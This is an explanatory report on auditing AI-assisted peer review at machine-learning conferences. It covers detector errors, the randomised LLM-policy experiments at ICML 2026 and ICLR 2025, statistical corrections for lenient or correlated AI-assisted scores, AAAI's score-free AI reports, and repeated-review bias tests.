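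If the missed reports are mostly polished ones, and polishing doesn't change scores, the 30% contamination doesn't affect the measured gap. The gap is then 0.90 times the advantage of the reports the detector caught, so that advantage is 0.16 points rather than 0.23. The average advantage across all AI-assisted reports would be lower still.

False alarms could create a score gap by themselves. "Commendable" is a word of praise, so a method that counts such words may flag human reviewers who liked the paper. Suppose the wrongly flagged 10% score papers one point higher than other human reviewers do. They would account for 0.10 points of the measured 0.14-point gap, and the remaining 0.04 would correspond to a true advantage of only about 0.07 points.

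An auditor can use old reports to test whether a detector tends to flag generous reviewers. GPTZero flagged 831 reports from the 2018 to 2023 ICLR conferences, all written before ChatGPT came out. If these reports gave higher scores than others on the same papers, the detector would be favoring generous reviewers. With 831 reports, the standard error would be about 0.07 points, so a one-point difference would be easy to detect.

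Detection errors can reverse the result. Suppose the AI-assisted reports that the detector catches score 0.1 points too high, while those it misses, whose reviewers took the model's verdict but wrote the text themselves, score 0.5 points too high. The measured gap would be 0.90 × 0.1 − 0.30 × 0.5 = −0.06, so AI-assisted reports would seem slightly harsher than human-written ones. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports a simulation in which errors related to the outcome reversed the sign of an estimate in this way.

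Farahat found a milder case in real data. He used a language model to label 35,618 job advertisements as remote or on-site, then compared their pay. The model rarely called an on-site job remote, so checking only the jobs labelled remote would have made the labels look very accurate. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. Based on the labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than on-site jobs, while the corrected figure was about 15%.

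Farahat therefore recommends checking a sample from both groups without showing the checkers the outcome. In peer review, the checkers would examine reports labelled human-written and reports labelled AI-assisted without seeing their scores. If a check of 500 reports from each group confirmed the shares of 90% and 30%, it would narrow the corrected advantage to between about 0.22 and 0.25 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.14 figure.

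Such a check is harder for peer review than for job advertisements, which usually state whether the job is remote. Checkers can't determine from a report alone how the reviewer wrote it, so they would need other evidence, such as the original assessments and model exchanges that ICLR now asks for. Some respondents to the ICML survey proposed that conferences provide a language model that logs its use. The logs would be reliable evidence of use inside the conference's system, but reviewers could still use another model outside it.

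## Do randomised experiments show that AI use raises scores?

At ICML 2026, organisers randomly decided whether some reviewers could use a language model, so reviewers' own preferences about using one did not affect the comparison. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers who were allowed to use a model gave almost the same scores as those who were not. But many reviewers used one despite being barred from doing so, which weakens the experiment's evidence about the effect of AI use.

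### What the two policies allowed

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025), by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the chairs then surveyed past reviewers and received 74 responses. About 40% strongly preferred a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use a model. The chairs therefore adopted both policies for the main track.

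The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and related work, and to polish text they had written. They could not ask it to assess the paper, identify strengths or weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the report. The chairs' top priority was to keep people in charge of evaluating papers. The experiment therefore compares a ban with limited help and doesn't test what happens when a conference lets models judge papers.

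Authors required the ban for 7,041 papers (29.4%) and accepted either policy for the rest. Of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% accepted either. Each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers. ICML never imposed the ban on anyone who preferred the permissive policy, so the third of reviewers who were probably keenest on AI were not randomised.

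### Randomising papers and randomising reviewers

Kim and colleagues analysed two randomised comparisons. For the first, ICML took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% of them to the ban. Only reviewers following the ban could review these 1,686 papers. The other 15,191 papers stayed under the permissive policy, and reviewers following either policy could review them. Judging by the numbers of reports, reviewers who were allowed to use a model wrote roughly 60% of the reports on this larger group.

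For the other comparison, ICML randomised individual reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one. It assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy after matching reviewers with papers, so the policy could not affect which papers they received. That avoids the assignment problem that Stelmakh and colleagues identified in the experiment on hiding authors' names. Kim and colleagues then compared scores within the 940 papers that had at least one report from each group.

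| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Permissive minus banned reviewers, same paper (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Report length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chairs' rating of the report (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |
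| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |

The published statistics imply that papers under the permissive policy scored about 0.014 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.05. Their acceptance rate was half a percentage point lower, with an interval of about two points either way. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

Reports were longer under the permissive policy in both comparisons. Area chairs also rated reports on papers under that policy slightly higher, but adjusting for length reduced the difference from 0.08 to 0.04. ICML's form listed reports that appear fully AI-generated among those deserving the lowest rating, so the rating is not a neutral measure of quality for this purpose.

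### From the effect of a policy to the effect of AI use

The experiment measures an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of assigning reviewers to a policy, whether or not they follow it. Suppose using AI adds half a point to a report's score. If all reviewers under the permissive policy used AI and none under the ban did, average scores would differ by half a point. If 60% used it under the permissive policy and 50% under the ban, the averages would differ by only 0.05 points.

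To recover the effect of AI use, an auditor can divide the difference in scores by the difference in use:

effect of AI use = difference in average score / difference in the share of AI-assisted reports

Estimating the effect of AI use on scores requires dividing by the difference in AI use between the randomised groups, which is hard to measure. The detector Pangram put this difference at 12.8 percentage points. Dividing the ends of the score interval by 0.128 gives a range from about −0.5 to +0.55 points. Using the anonymous survey's difference of 69 percentage points instead would narrow the range to about ±0.10 points.

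The same calculation applies to the comparison of papers. Pangram labelled 58.8% of the reports on papers that ICML had moved to the ban as human-written, and 37.0% of those on papers under the permissive policy.

| Comparison and measure of AI use | Difference in use (percentage points) | Range for the effect of AI use (points on ICML's scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised reviewers, Pangram | 12.8 | −0.52 to 0.55 |
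| Randomised reviewers, survey | 69 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Randomised papers, Pangram | 21.8 | −0.11 to 0.23 |

These ranges are calculated as if the difference in AI use were exactly 12.8 percentage points. Pangram analysed only 500 reports from each group of randomised reviewers, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 percentage points. If it were 7, the range for the effect on scores would be about one point either way.

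The score advantage of 0.14 points at ICLR 2024 was on a scale from 1 to 10, which spans nine points. ICML's scale spans five, so the equivalent there is 0.14 × 5/9, or about 0.08 points. Rescaling by how much two reviewers of the same paper typically disagree at each conference gives almost the same answer. All three ranges include both zero and 0.08, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out an advantage of that size.

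Whether the experiment rules out a larger advantage depends on which measure of AI use is right. The 0.24-point gap that Sharma and colleagues found on human-written papers at ICLR is equivalent to about 0.13 points at ICML. That is outside the survey-based range but inside both Pangram-based ranges.

The survey includes reviewers who had chosen their policy, so it probably overstates the difference in use among the randomised reviewers. Pangram probably understates this difference, because it labels about three-quarters of polished reports as human-written. If all the extra use under the permissive policy were polishing, a true difference of about 50 percentage points would appear as 13.

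In that case the range would be about ±0.14, but it would apply only to polishing, which is the use least likely to change a score. We still wouldn't know whether drafting a report with a model raises its score.

Better compliance would help more than a larger conference. If all reviewers followed their assigned condition, the randomised comparison would need about 1,500 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 points. With AI use differing by only 12.8 percentage points between the conditions, it would need about 90,000.

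### What the conversion assumes

Dividing by the difference in AI use is valid only if the policy affects scores through AI use alone. But a ban might also, for example, make reviewers harsher because they resent it, or less forgiving of a difficult proof because they have to work through it unaided.

ICML's enforcement also affected the two groups differently. Agarwal and colleagues report that the conference deleted reports from the group under the ban if it found its hidden markers in them. It also removed 51 reviewers, with all their reports, because more than half of their reports contained the markers. The group under the ban therefore lost its most blatant AI-written reports. The resulting bias is probably small, since ICML found the markers in only about 1.5% of that group's reports. If those reports scored half a point too high, deleting them would lower the group's average by less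 than 0.01 points.

The calculation also assumes that the ban did not lead anyone to use AI more. Its result then applies only to reports where the policy changed whether the reviewer used a model. It excludes reviewers who would use one despite a ban and those who would never use one. If the reviewers who ignore bans are also the most likely to adopt a model's verdict, the experiment leaves out those most important to an audit.

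Reviewers can also influence each other. If a generous AI-assisted report persuades a stricter colleague to raise a score, the gap between their final scores shrinks even though AI use has helped the paper. Comparing final scores within the same paper would miss this benefit. Comparing scores between papers would capture it, but only papers under the permissive policy could get reviewers who had asked for that policy. If those reviewers are more lenient or harsher than others, the difference in scores reflects that as well as any effect of AI.

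Finally, the calculation treats all AI use alike, although the policy mostly changed the uses it allowed. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it prohibited. But the hidden markers, which catch copied text, were only 1.4 percentage points more common in reports written under the permissive policy than in those written under the ban. If copied reports scored half a point too high and no other AI use affected scores, this difference would raise the average by 0.007 points. Even if the markers caught only one copied report in five, the increase would be 0.035 points. The experiment could not reliably detect either amount.

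The policies did change how reviewers used AI, so Kim and colleagues argue that non-compliance alone can't explain the near-zero results. But the change may have been too small, or mainly in uses that don't affect scores.

### Feedback on reports at ICLR 2025

An earlier experiment gave reviewers AI feedback on reports they had already written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how ICLR 2025 randomly divided its papers into three equal groups. The conference selected none, half or all of each paper's reports for feedback, depending on the group. It selected 22,467 reports for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

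An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected report, a system of five language models read it alongside the paper and checked it for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

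The system had no access to the scores. It was instructed to ignore comments about strengths and ratings, and its designers did not want it to add new ideas to the report. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and neither authors nor area chairs saw it.

Reviewers received feedback on 18,946 reports and revised 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They changed at least one score before the discussion with authors in 8.1% of cases, compared with 7.5% in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues found no significant difference in the average size or direction of score changes, either before or during that discussion.

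The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected report and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference was not significant (95% interval about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points), so the experiment can't exclude a modest effect on acceptance. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar consider the result consistent with the system's purpose of improving discussion, not arguing for or against papers. They also note that ignored feedback dilutes the measured effects.

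This is reasonable evidence that a conference can add a narrowly designed AI tool without a large change in scores. It is weak evidence about the effect of drafting reviews with AI, because reviewers had already chosen a score before the system gave feedback, and reviewers in both groups could have used other models while writing their original reports.

The study also shows how a comparison without randomisation can mislead. Among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised their reports later raised their overall scores significantly more than those who did not. The randomised groups showed no such difference. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, so those who revised may already have been more engaged. However, the feedback could also have had a small real effect that did not show in the group average because most reviewers made no revisions.

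### Why the observational studies find a gap

The experiments and the observational studies may be consistent on scores, since an advantage of 0.08 points fits the ICML data. They are harder to reconcile on acceptance. At ICLR 2024, papers with one AI-assisted report were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers with none. By Pangram's count, ICML papers under the permissive policy had on average about 0.8 more AI-assisted reports than papers under the ban. If each of those reports added 3.1 points, the acceptance rate under the permissive policy should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was half a point lower, and the interval for the difference extends only to about 1.7 points in favour of the permissive policy.

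This suggests that the ICLR estimate is too high for the kinds of AI use that ICML's policy changed. It may partly reflect differences between papers that the matching missed. It may still be right for reports that a model largely wrote, which the permissive policy did not allow. The mismatch is not conclusive, because both estimates are uncertain and the two rely on different detectors.

ICML's organisers could also use their records to check whether differences between reviewers explain the observational gap. They could compare reviewers who had asked for the permissive policy with those randomly assigned to it, using reports on the same papers. Pangram labelled 29% of reports human-written among reviewers who had asked for the policy, and 37% among all those who accepted either policy and ended up under the permissive one. Since apparent AI use was fairly similar in the two groups, a large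 gap in their scores would suggest that one group was more lenient.

The type of AI use is another plausible explanation, because models that judge papers themselves can score them higher than human reviewers do. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They told it to be critical and gave it, for each possible score, a reference paper that had received that score from all its human reviewers. The model still gave higher scores than the human reviewers did to papers they had rated low, and its scores for strong papers were closer to theirs.

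Even an unbiased model would produce part of this pattern, because some papers get low human scores through bad luck. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this and still found the pattern in real AI-assisted reports. A reviewer who adopts a model's verdict could therefore raise the scores of weak papers, even if using a model to polish the review's wording does not.

An effect limited to weak papers would also be hard to see in ICML's averages. Sharma and colleagues' gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points on weak papers is equivalent to about 0.25 points at ICML. If AI use on those papers rose by 22 percentage points, their average score would rise by about 0.055, and the average across all papers by less. Kim and colleagues also compared the full distributions of paper scores and found no significant difference. The standard deviation was slightly smaller under the permissive policy (0.72 against 0.74),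 which is consistent with compression, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

ICML could narrow down these explanations by running a detector on all 90,822 main-track reports and calculating the observational score gap for the same reviewers, papers and scale as in the experiment. If AI-labelled reports scored higher even among the randomised reviewers, organisers could check whether the gap was concentrated in weak papers or in reports that a model had largely written.

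NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to change AI use more directly. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work unaided, to use a language model with minimal guidance, or to use one with more structured guidance. The same reviewer can work under different conditions on different papers, which lets investigators cancel out that reviewer's usual leniency. The reviewing site logs every exchange with the model, so investigators can distinguish a request to explain a proof from a request for a verdict. However, participation is voluntary for authors and reviewers, and reviewers assigned to work unaided could still use a model elsewhere.

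## Can a leniency correction work when many reviewers use the same models?

Once an audit has estimated the score advantage, a conference could subtract it from every AI-assisted score, as it would correct for one reviewer's leniency. The additive model behind this correction assumes that reviewers make independent errors and that each reviewer has a constant offset specific to that person. All of these assumptions are less likely to hold when reviewers use the same language models.

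### Errors that reviewers share

In the NeurIPS 2014 data, leniency adds 0.24 to the variance of a score and individual opinion adds 1.27, so a single report's score differs from the paper's shared quality with a variance of 1.51. If these differences are independent across reports, they partly cancel when averaged, and averaging three reports reduces the variance to 1.51/3, or about 0.50.

Errors cancel less when they point the same way, as they would if three reviewers asked the same model about a proof and it missed the same gap each time. For *n* reports with equally correlated errors:

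error variance of the average = (1.51 / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

The 0.3 correlation between AI-assisted reports in the table is illustrative, not measured. The table also assumes that unaided reviewers make independent errors and that every report counts equally.

| Reports on a paper | Error variance of the average | Worth how many independent reports? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unaided | 0.50 | 3.0 |
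| 3 AI-assisted | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 4 AI-assisted | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 3 AI-assisted and 1 unaided | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited AI-assisted | 0.45 | 3.3 |

A fourth report helps much more if its reviewer doesn't use AI. Subtracting a constant from the AI-assisted scores doesn't change these figures, because it shifts the average but not the correlation.

Agreement between reviewers also becomes misleading, because the additive model's estimate of a paper's quality includes any mistake the reviewers share. With three AI-assisted reports per paper, the model would attribute 83% of the variation in average scores to quality, up from 72% with independent reports, but the true share would have fallen to 61%. An area chair who treated three matching scores as three separate confirmations would make the same error.

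A shared model could still be useful if it made each report accurate enough. In this example, three AI-assisted reports would do as well as three unaided ones only if the model cut the error variance of a single report by three-eighths, from 1.51 to 0.94.

Using different models may not restore independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better weighting of the votes recovered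 at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

Human annotators' errors were also correlated, though less strongly. Sorting sentence pairs is very different from reviewing a paper, and a reviewer who uses a model adds their own judgement, so the correlation between AI-assisted scores could be well below 0.39. Baumann and colleagues found that fully AI-generated reports on the same paper resemble one another more than human ones do, but similar wording doesn't prove that the scores share errors.

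An auditor could estimate the shared error from papers with two AI-assisted and two human-written reports. The calculation uses covariances, which measure how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. If AI-assisted reports agree with each other only because they track the same quality as human ones, then:

covariance of AI-assisted pairs = (covariance of mixed pairs)² / covariance of human pairs

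If human pairs have a covariance of 1.28 and mixed pairs 1.02, AI-assisted pairs should have a covariance of about 0.81. If the auditor finds 1.26 instead, the extra 0.45 comes from something that AI-assisted reports share with each other but not with human reports. This may be a common error or a real flaw that models find and people miss. Papers with planted errors could help distinguish the two.

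Shared errors also distort the leniency estimates of reviewers who don't use AI. Suppose Anna scores four papers accurately without AI, while her two colleagues on each paper rely on an AI model that overrates it. If her scores average 0.45 points below the scores predicted from their reports, the additive model will estimate that she is about 0.16 points too harsh and raise her scores by that amount.

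### Why subtracting a constant is not enough

In the ICLR data of Sharma and colleagues, AI-assisted reports raised the scores of weak papers by about 0.45 points and those of stronger papers by almost nothing. Subtracting the average advantage of 0.25 points therefore corrects weak papers too little and strong papers too much, and leaves the gap between their scores about 0.45 points too small.

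A slope term can widen that distance again. In the next table, the quality scores are invented and the excesses are those just given. The slope correction is the straight line that puts the weak and strong papers right:

corrected score = (AI-assisted score − 0.79) / 0.89

| Paper | Quality | AI-assisted score | After subtracting 0.25 | After the slope correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
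| Medium | 5 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Strong | 7 | 7.00 | 6.75 | 7.00 |

The line corrects the scores at both ends of the quality range but takes a quarter of a point off the medium paper, which is more likely to be near the acceptance cutoff. This happens because the excess is concentrated among weak papers rather than shrinking steadily as quality rises, and a straight line can't fit this pattern. A curve could, but it would need more data.

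When many reviewers use the same models, a conference has more data to work with than when it calibrates individuals, because it could fit one slope or curve to thousands of AI-assisted reports. The condition that Tan and colleagues proved, which links reviewers through pairs of shared papers, applies when each reviewer has a separate slope.

A single correction would still be wrong for most reports if reviewers use AI in different ways. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review human-written papers from ICLR 2025, it scored them 1.62 points above the human reviewers on average. If reviewers adopted such a score in 15% of AI-assisted reports and used a model only for polishing in the other 85%, AI-assisted scores would be about 0.24 points higher on average. Subtracting 0.25 from every AI-assisted score would make 85% of them less accurate and leave the rest almost 1.4 points too high.

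A slope also cannot restore information lost when scores are compressed. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a score between 6 and 7, whatever its quality. If a weak and a strong paper both get a 6, any formula that uses only the score will give them the same corrected score.

The small differences that remain after compression can also be mostly noise. Among the models Fichtl and colleagues tested, GPT-5's scores would need to be stretched by a factor of 1.8 to match the human gap between accepted and rejected papers, and Qwen3's by a factor of 17. Stretching by 17 would turn a random half-point difference between two papers into more than eight points. Llama 4's gap was slightly negative, so no positive factor would work.

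Stretching recovers the original scores only if compression shrank the noise along with the differences in quality. A simple check is the correlation with human scores, which was 0.62 for GPT-5. Applying the same shift or stretch to all of GPT-5's scores can't improve that correlation or make GPT-5 better at telling papers apart, though it can put its scores on the same scale as other reviewers' scores.

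AI-assisted reports lose much less information than these fully generated ones. In the ICLR data from 2024 and 2025, Sharma and colleagues counted a report as agreeing with the decision if it gave an accepted paper a score above 5 or a rejected paper a score of 5 or below. Human-written reports agreed 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted ones 73.8%. This is not an independent test, because the decisions drew on both kinds of report, but it suggests that these scores would need at most a mild correction.

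### The same reviewer with and without a model

Suppose Ben is one point lenient, and a model adds another 0.4 points on the two of his four papers where he uses it. Over the four reports, he averages 1.2 points above his colleagues. Ignoring shrinkage, the additive model subtracts 1.2 from all his scores, which leaves the AI-assisted ones 0.2 points too high and the unaided ones 0.2 points too low. A profile built over several years has the same problem if Ben's use of AI changes.

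Comparing Ben's AI-assisted reports with his unaided ones separates his own leniency from the model's effect. He scores 1.4 points above his colleagues with the model and 1.0 without it, so the model adds 0.4 points.

Real scores are too noisy for this to work on one person. If a reviewer writes two reports of each kind and every paper has three other reports, the standard error of that reviewer's difference is about 1.3 points, based on the 2014 variances. A conference could estimate an average effect from thousands of reviewers, but not a personal correction for Ben.

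The comparison cancels a constant offset in a reviewer's scores but not compression of their range. Carla, who avoids low scores, rates weak papers above her colleagues even when she works unaided. If she uses a model mainly on weak papers, the auditor will mistake the effect of her habit for an effect of the model. The estimated effect also shrinks if a paper is so hard that all its reviewers use a model, because the scores that Ben's are compared with rise too. If the records show which reviewers worked unaided, an auditor can reduce this problem by comparing Ben's scores only with theirs.

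Randomly assigning AI use paper by paper, as in the NeurIPS experiment, prevents reviewers from choosing which papers to use AI on. But using AI on one paper may still affect a reviewer's unaided report on another, because the reviewer may spend the time saved on that second paper.

An auditor needs a code that links all of one reviewer's reports, a record of whether AI was available and used for each, the scores before discussion, and the same information about each paper's other reviewers. NeurIPS replaces all identities with random strings, so an auditor can compare one reviewer's reports only if that reviewer keeps the same string across papers. But a consistent string also makes reviewers easier to identify, since a colleague who recognises one report then knows who wrote the others.

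Correcting scores also creates a privacy risk. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to identify it. Suppose a conference publishes its scores and decisions but hides the reviewers' names. Two papers have one report each, and outsiders know which of the two reviewers is strict and which is lenient. If the conference accepts the paper with the lower score, outsiders can infer that the strict reviewer wrote its report.

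Ding and colleagues protect reviewers' anonymity by adding chance to the decision. If the conference accepts the paper it believes is better only 90% of the time, and both assignments of reviewers were equally likely, an outsider who sees the lower-scored paper accepted will correctly guess who reviewed which paper 90% of the time instead of always. The drawback is that the conference accepts the paper it thinks is worse one time in ten. The study covered only two papers and two reviewers whose scoring habits were already public, so it is unclear how large the risk is at a real conference.

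A correction for AI use could also reveal that a particular report was AI-assisted. Measuring the average effect without changing any decisions is much safer, because the conference can keep the linked records private and publish only aggregate results.

### Penalising disclosure or separating reviewers

Instead of using a statistical correction, a conference could give less weight to scores from reviewers who disclose AI use. This would mainly hurt the paper's authors, and reviewers who wanted their scores to count fully could choose not to disclose. Kim and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which over half of employees reported concealing their AI use at work. In the earlier example, the 85% who only polished their text would have little reason to hide it. If they disclosed and the 15% who adopted the model's score did not, the policy would reduce the weight of only the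 accurate scores.

A ban makes honest disclosure harder still. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that reviewers who broke the rules can't admit to using AI, and those who followed them have no way to prove it. It proposes a tiered statement that distinguishes uses such as language checking and literature retrieval. Chakravorti and colleagues suggest a short checklist that doesn't ask for prompts or the names of tools.

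QIP shows the answers to its programme committee to inform discussion of the report, and members may then informally discount a report whose reviewer disclosed AI use. A conference that wants to measure score bias could hide the answers from everyone who influences decisions.

Chakravorti and colleagues also propose requesting revisions to unreliable reports, adding reviewers or giving those reports less weight. These responses depend on the report's content, so reviewers gain nothing by hiding AI use. They would miss an inflated score in a well-written report, although adding a reviewer who doesn't use AI would reduce that score's influence.

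Putting AI-assisted and unaided reviewers in separate pools avoids mixing the two kinds of score on one paper, but the conference can then make the pools' scores comparable only through papers that both pools review. If each pool writes one report on a shared paper, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, using the 2014 variances, so 1,200 shared papers would estimate the average gap with a standard error of about 0.05. The conference could correct for the gap without knowing whether it came from the models or from the people who chose them, but it would need enough weak and strong papers in the sample to check whether the gap changes with quality.

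Even if scores from the two pools were comparable, they would not be equally reliable. At the illustrative correlation of 0.3, the error variance would be 0.81 for papers in the AI-assisted pool and 0.50 for those in the unaided pool. Some reviewers in the unaided pool might also have used AI, since Pangram flagged about half of the sampled reports on papers under ICML's ban.

It is better to give every paper the same mix of reports from the two pools, for example two from each. A constant difference in leniency between the pools then leaves the papers' order unchanged. Compression and shared errors remain, but every paper has some protection from both. Among ICML's permissive papers, the share of reviewers working under the permissive policy ranged from none to all, and Kim and colleagues found similar outcomes whatever the share. This suggests that the gap between the two groups of reviewers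 was small, although ICML did not randomise the mix and the permissive policy allowed only limited help.

### AI reports without scores at AAAI-26

The third alternative is to accept a model's comments but not its score. AAAI tried this for its 2026 conference, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI report. AAAI told authors in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) that these reports would not include scores, ratings or recommendations and would not replace any human reviewers.

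The system used OpenAI models and examined each paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The models could search the web for related work and run code to check results. They then criticised and revised their own draft. Producing all the reports took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

Each AI report appeared alongside at least two human ones in the first phase of review. Senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers advanced to the second phase. In that phase, more human reviewers joined, and authors could reply to every report, including the AI one.

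To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a model insert 783 errors into published papers, one in each altered copy. The system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). However, another model judged whether the system had found each error.

Authors and committee members also returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one report, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

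| Statement about the report | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors itself | 0.22 worse |

Of those who rated AI reports, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI report raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly, which supports leaving the overall score to people.

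The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reports but 29% of the ratings of AI reports, and they preferred the AI reports more strongly than committee members did. Part of any overall difference in ratings between the two kinds of report may therefore reflect who answered.

Leaving out a model's score keeps its leniency and compression out of the average, but its comments can still change the scores people give. Only 13.8% of committee members who responded said the AI report had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. But people may not notice such an influence. Because all of a paper's reviewers can read the same AI report, even a small influence could give them a shared error.

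*Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) recommends withholding the AI report until all the human reviewers have submitted theirs and held a first discussion. The AI report then couldn't influence the early human scores, and any later changes would be on record. Reviewers could still consult a model themselves before submitting.

The AAAI pilot can't show whether the reports changed scores or decisions, because every paper received one. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a follow-up at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, that compares the usefulness and factual accuracy of reports written by AI tools, not their effect on scores.

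A conference could measure the effect by giving AI reports to a random half of its papers. If it had as many papers as AAAI-26, two human scores for each, and the same score variances as in 2014, the difference in average score would have a standard error of about 0.02 points. The conference would control which papers received a report, which would avoid the non-compliance that weakened ICML's experiment. Many researchers might accept such a trial. In the ICML survey, 31.7% of respondents supported piloting labelled AI reports for authors who opt in, another 22.2% supported them for every paper, and 29.9% opposed them.

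## What can be tested by having a model review the same paper repeatedly?

A person who reviews a paper twice remembers the first time. A language model starts each new session with no memory of earlier ones, so an auditor can give it the same paper again with one feature changed and see whether the report changes. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the paper, the model version, the instructions and the settings.
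2. Make a copy of the paper that differs in one feature.
3. Have the model review both copies several times, each time in a new session.
4. Average each copy's scores, take the difference, and do the same for more papers. Then compare the mean difference with the variation between runs on an unchanged paper.

The last comparison is necessary because a model may score the same paper differently each time. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models each review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 points for four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a model reviews two copies of each of 150 papers, and each copy twice, the mean score difference between copies has a standard error of about 0.04 points when the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 0.10 points when it is 1.24.

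The edit can also have side effects. Deleting a paragraph about limitations makes the paper shorter, and a model might react to the length. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) therefore compared two versions of each of 21 papers, one missing its statement of limitations and the other missing the same amount of background text. The models' estimates of how the papers ranked among all submissions differed by only about one percentile point, which could be chance. Admitting limitations did not seem to lower the estimates.

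An auditor doesn't need to know a paper's true quality for this test, only whether a change to the paper should affect its score. A reliable shift in the score after an irrelevant change is a bias, and if a change makes the work worse, a review that misses it is faulty.

### Disclosing AI use

ICLR now requires authors to state how they used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and changed only this statement, using up to nine versions for each submission that ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Five language models and Jev, a system that gives a probability for each possible rating, produced 23,652 reviews for about $1,380 in total. Each of the six produced two reviews of every version it was assigned.

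The table shows the results when the models gave a rating without first writing a report. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| AI reviewer | Average rating, no AI use | Change: AI polished the writing | Change: AI agent ran the experiments | Change: AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | 8.43 | −0.01 | −0.11* | −2.42* |
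| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | −0.06 | −0.48* | −0.52* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | −0.05 | −0.19* | −0.37* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45* |

Statements about help with code or research ideas made no significant difference either. Having the model write a report first usually reduced the penalties, and cut Flash's penalty for a fully AI-written paper from 4.12 points to 0.51.

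One could defend the lower ratings, since a reviewer can't check everything and may have reason to doubt experiments that an AI agent ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that such doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence more closely, but the models lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. The study used only one wording for each level of AI use, so it can't show which part of a statement the models reacted to. For example, of the statements that reported AI use, only the one about a fully AI-written paper didn't say the authors took responsibility.

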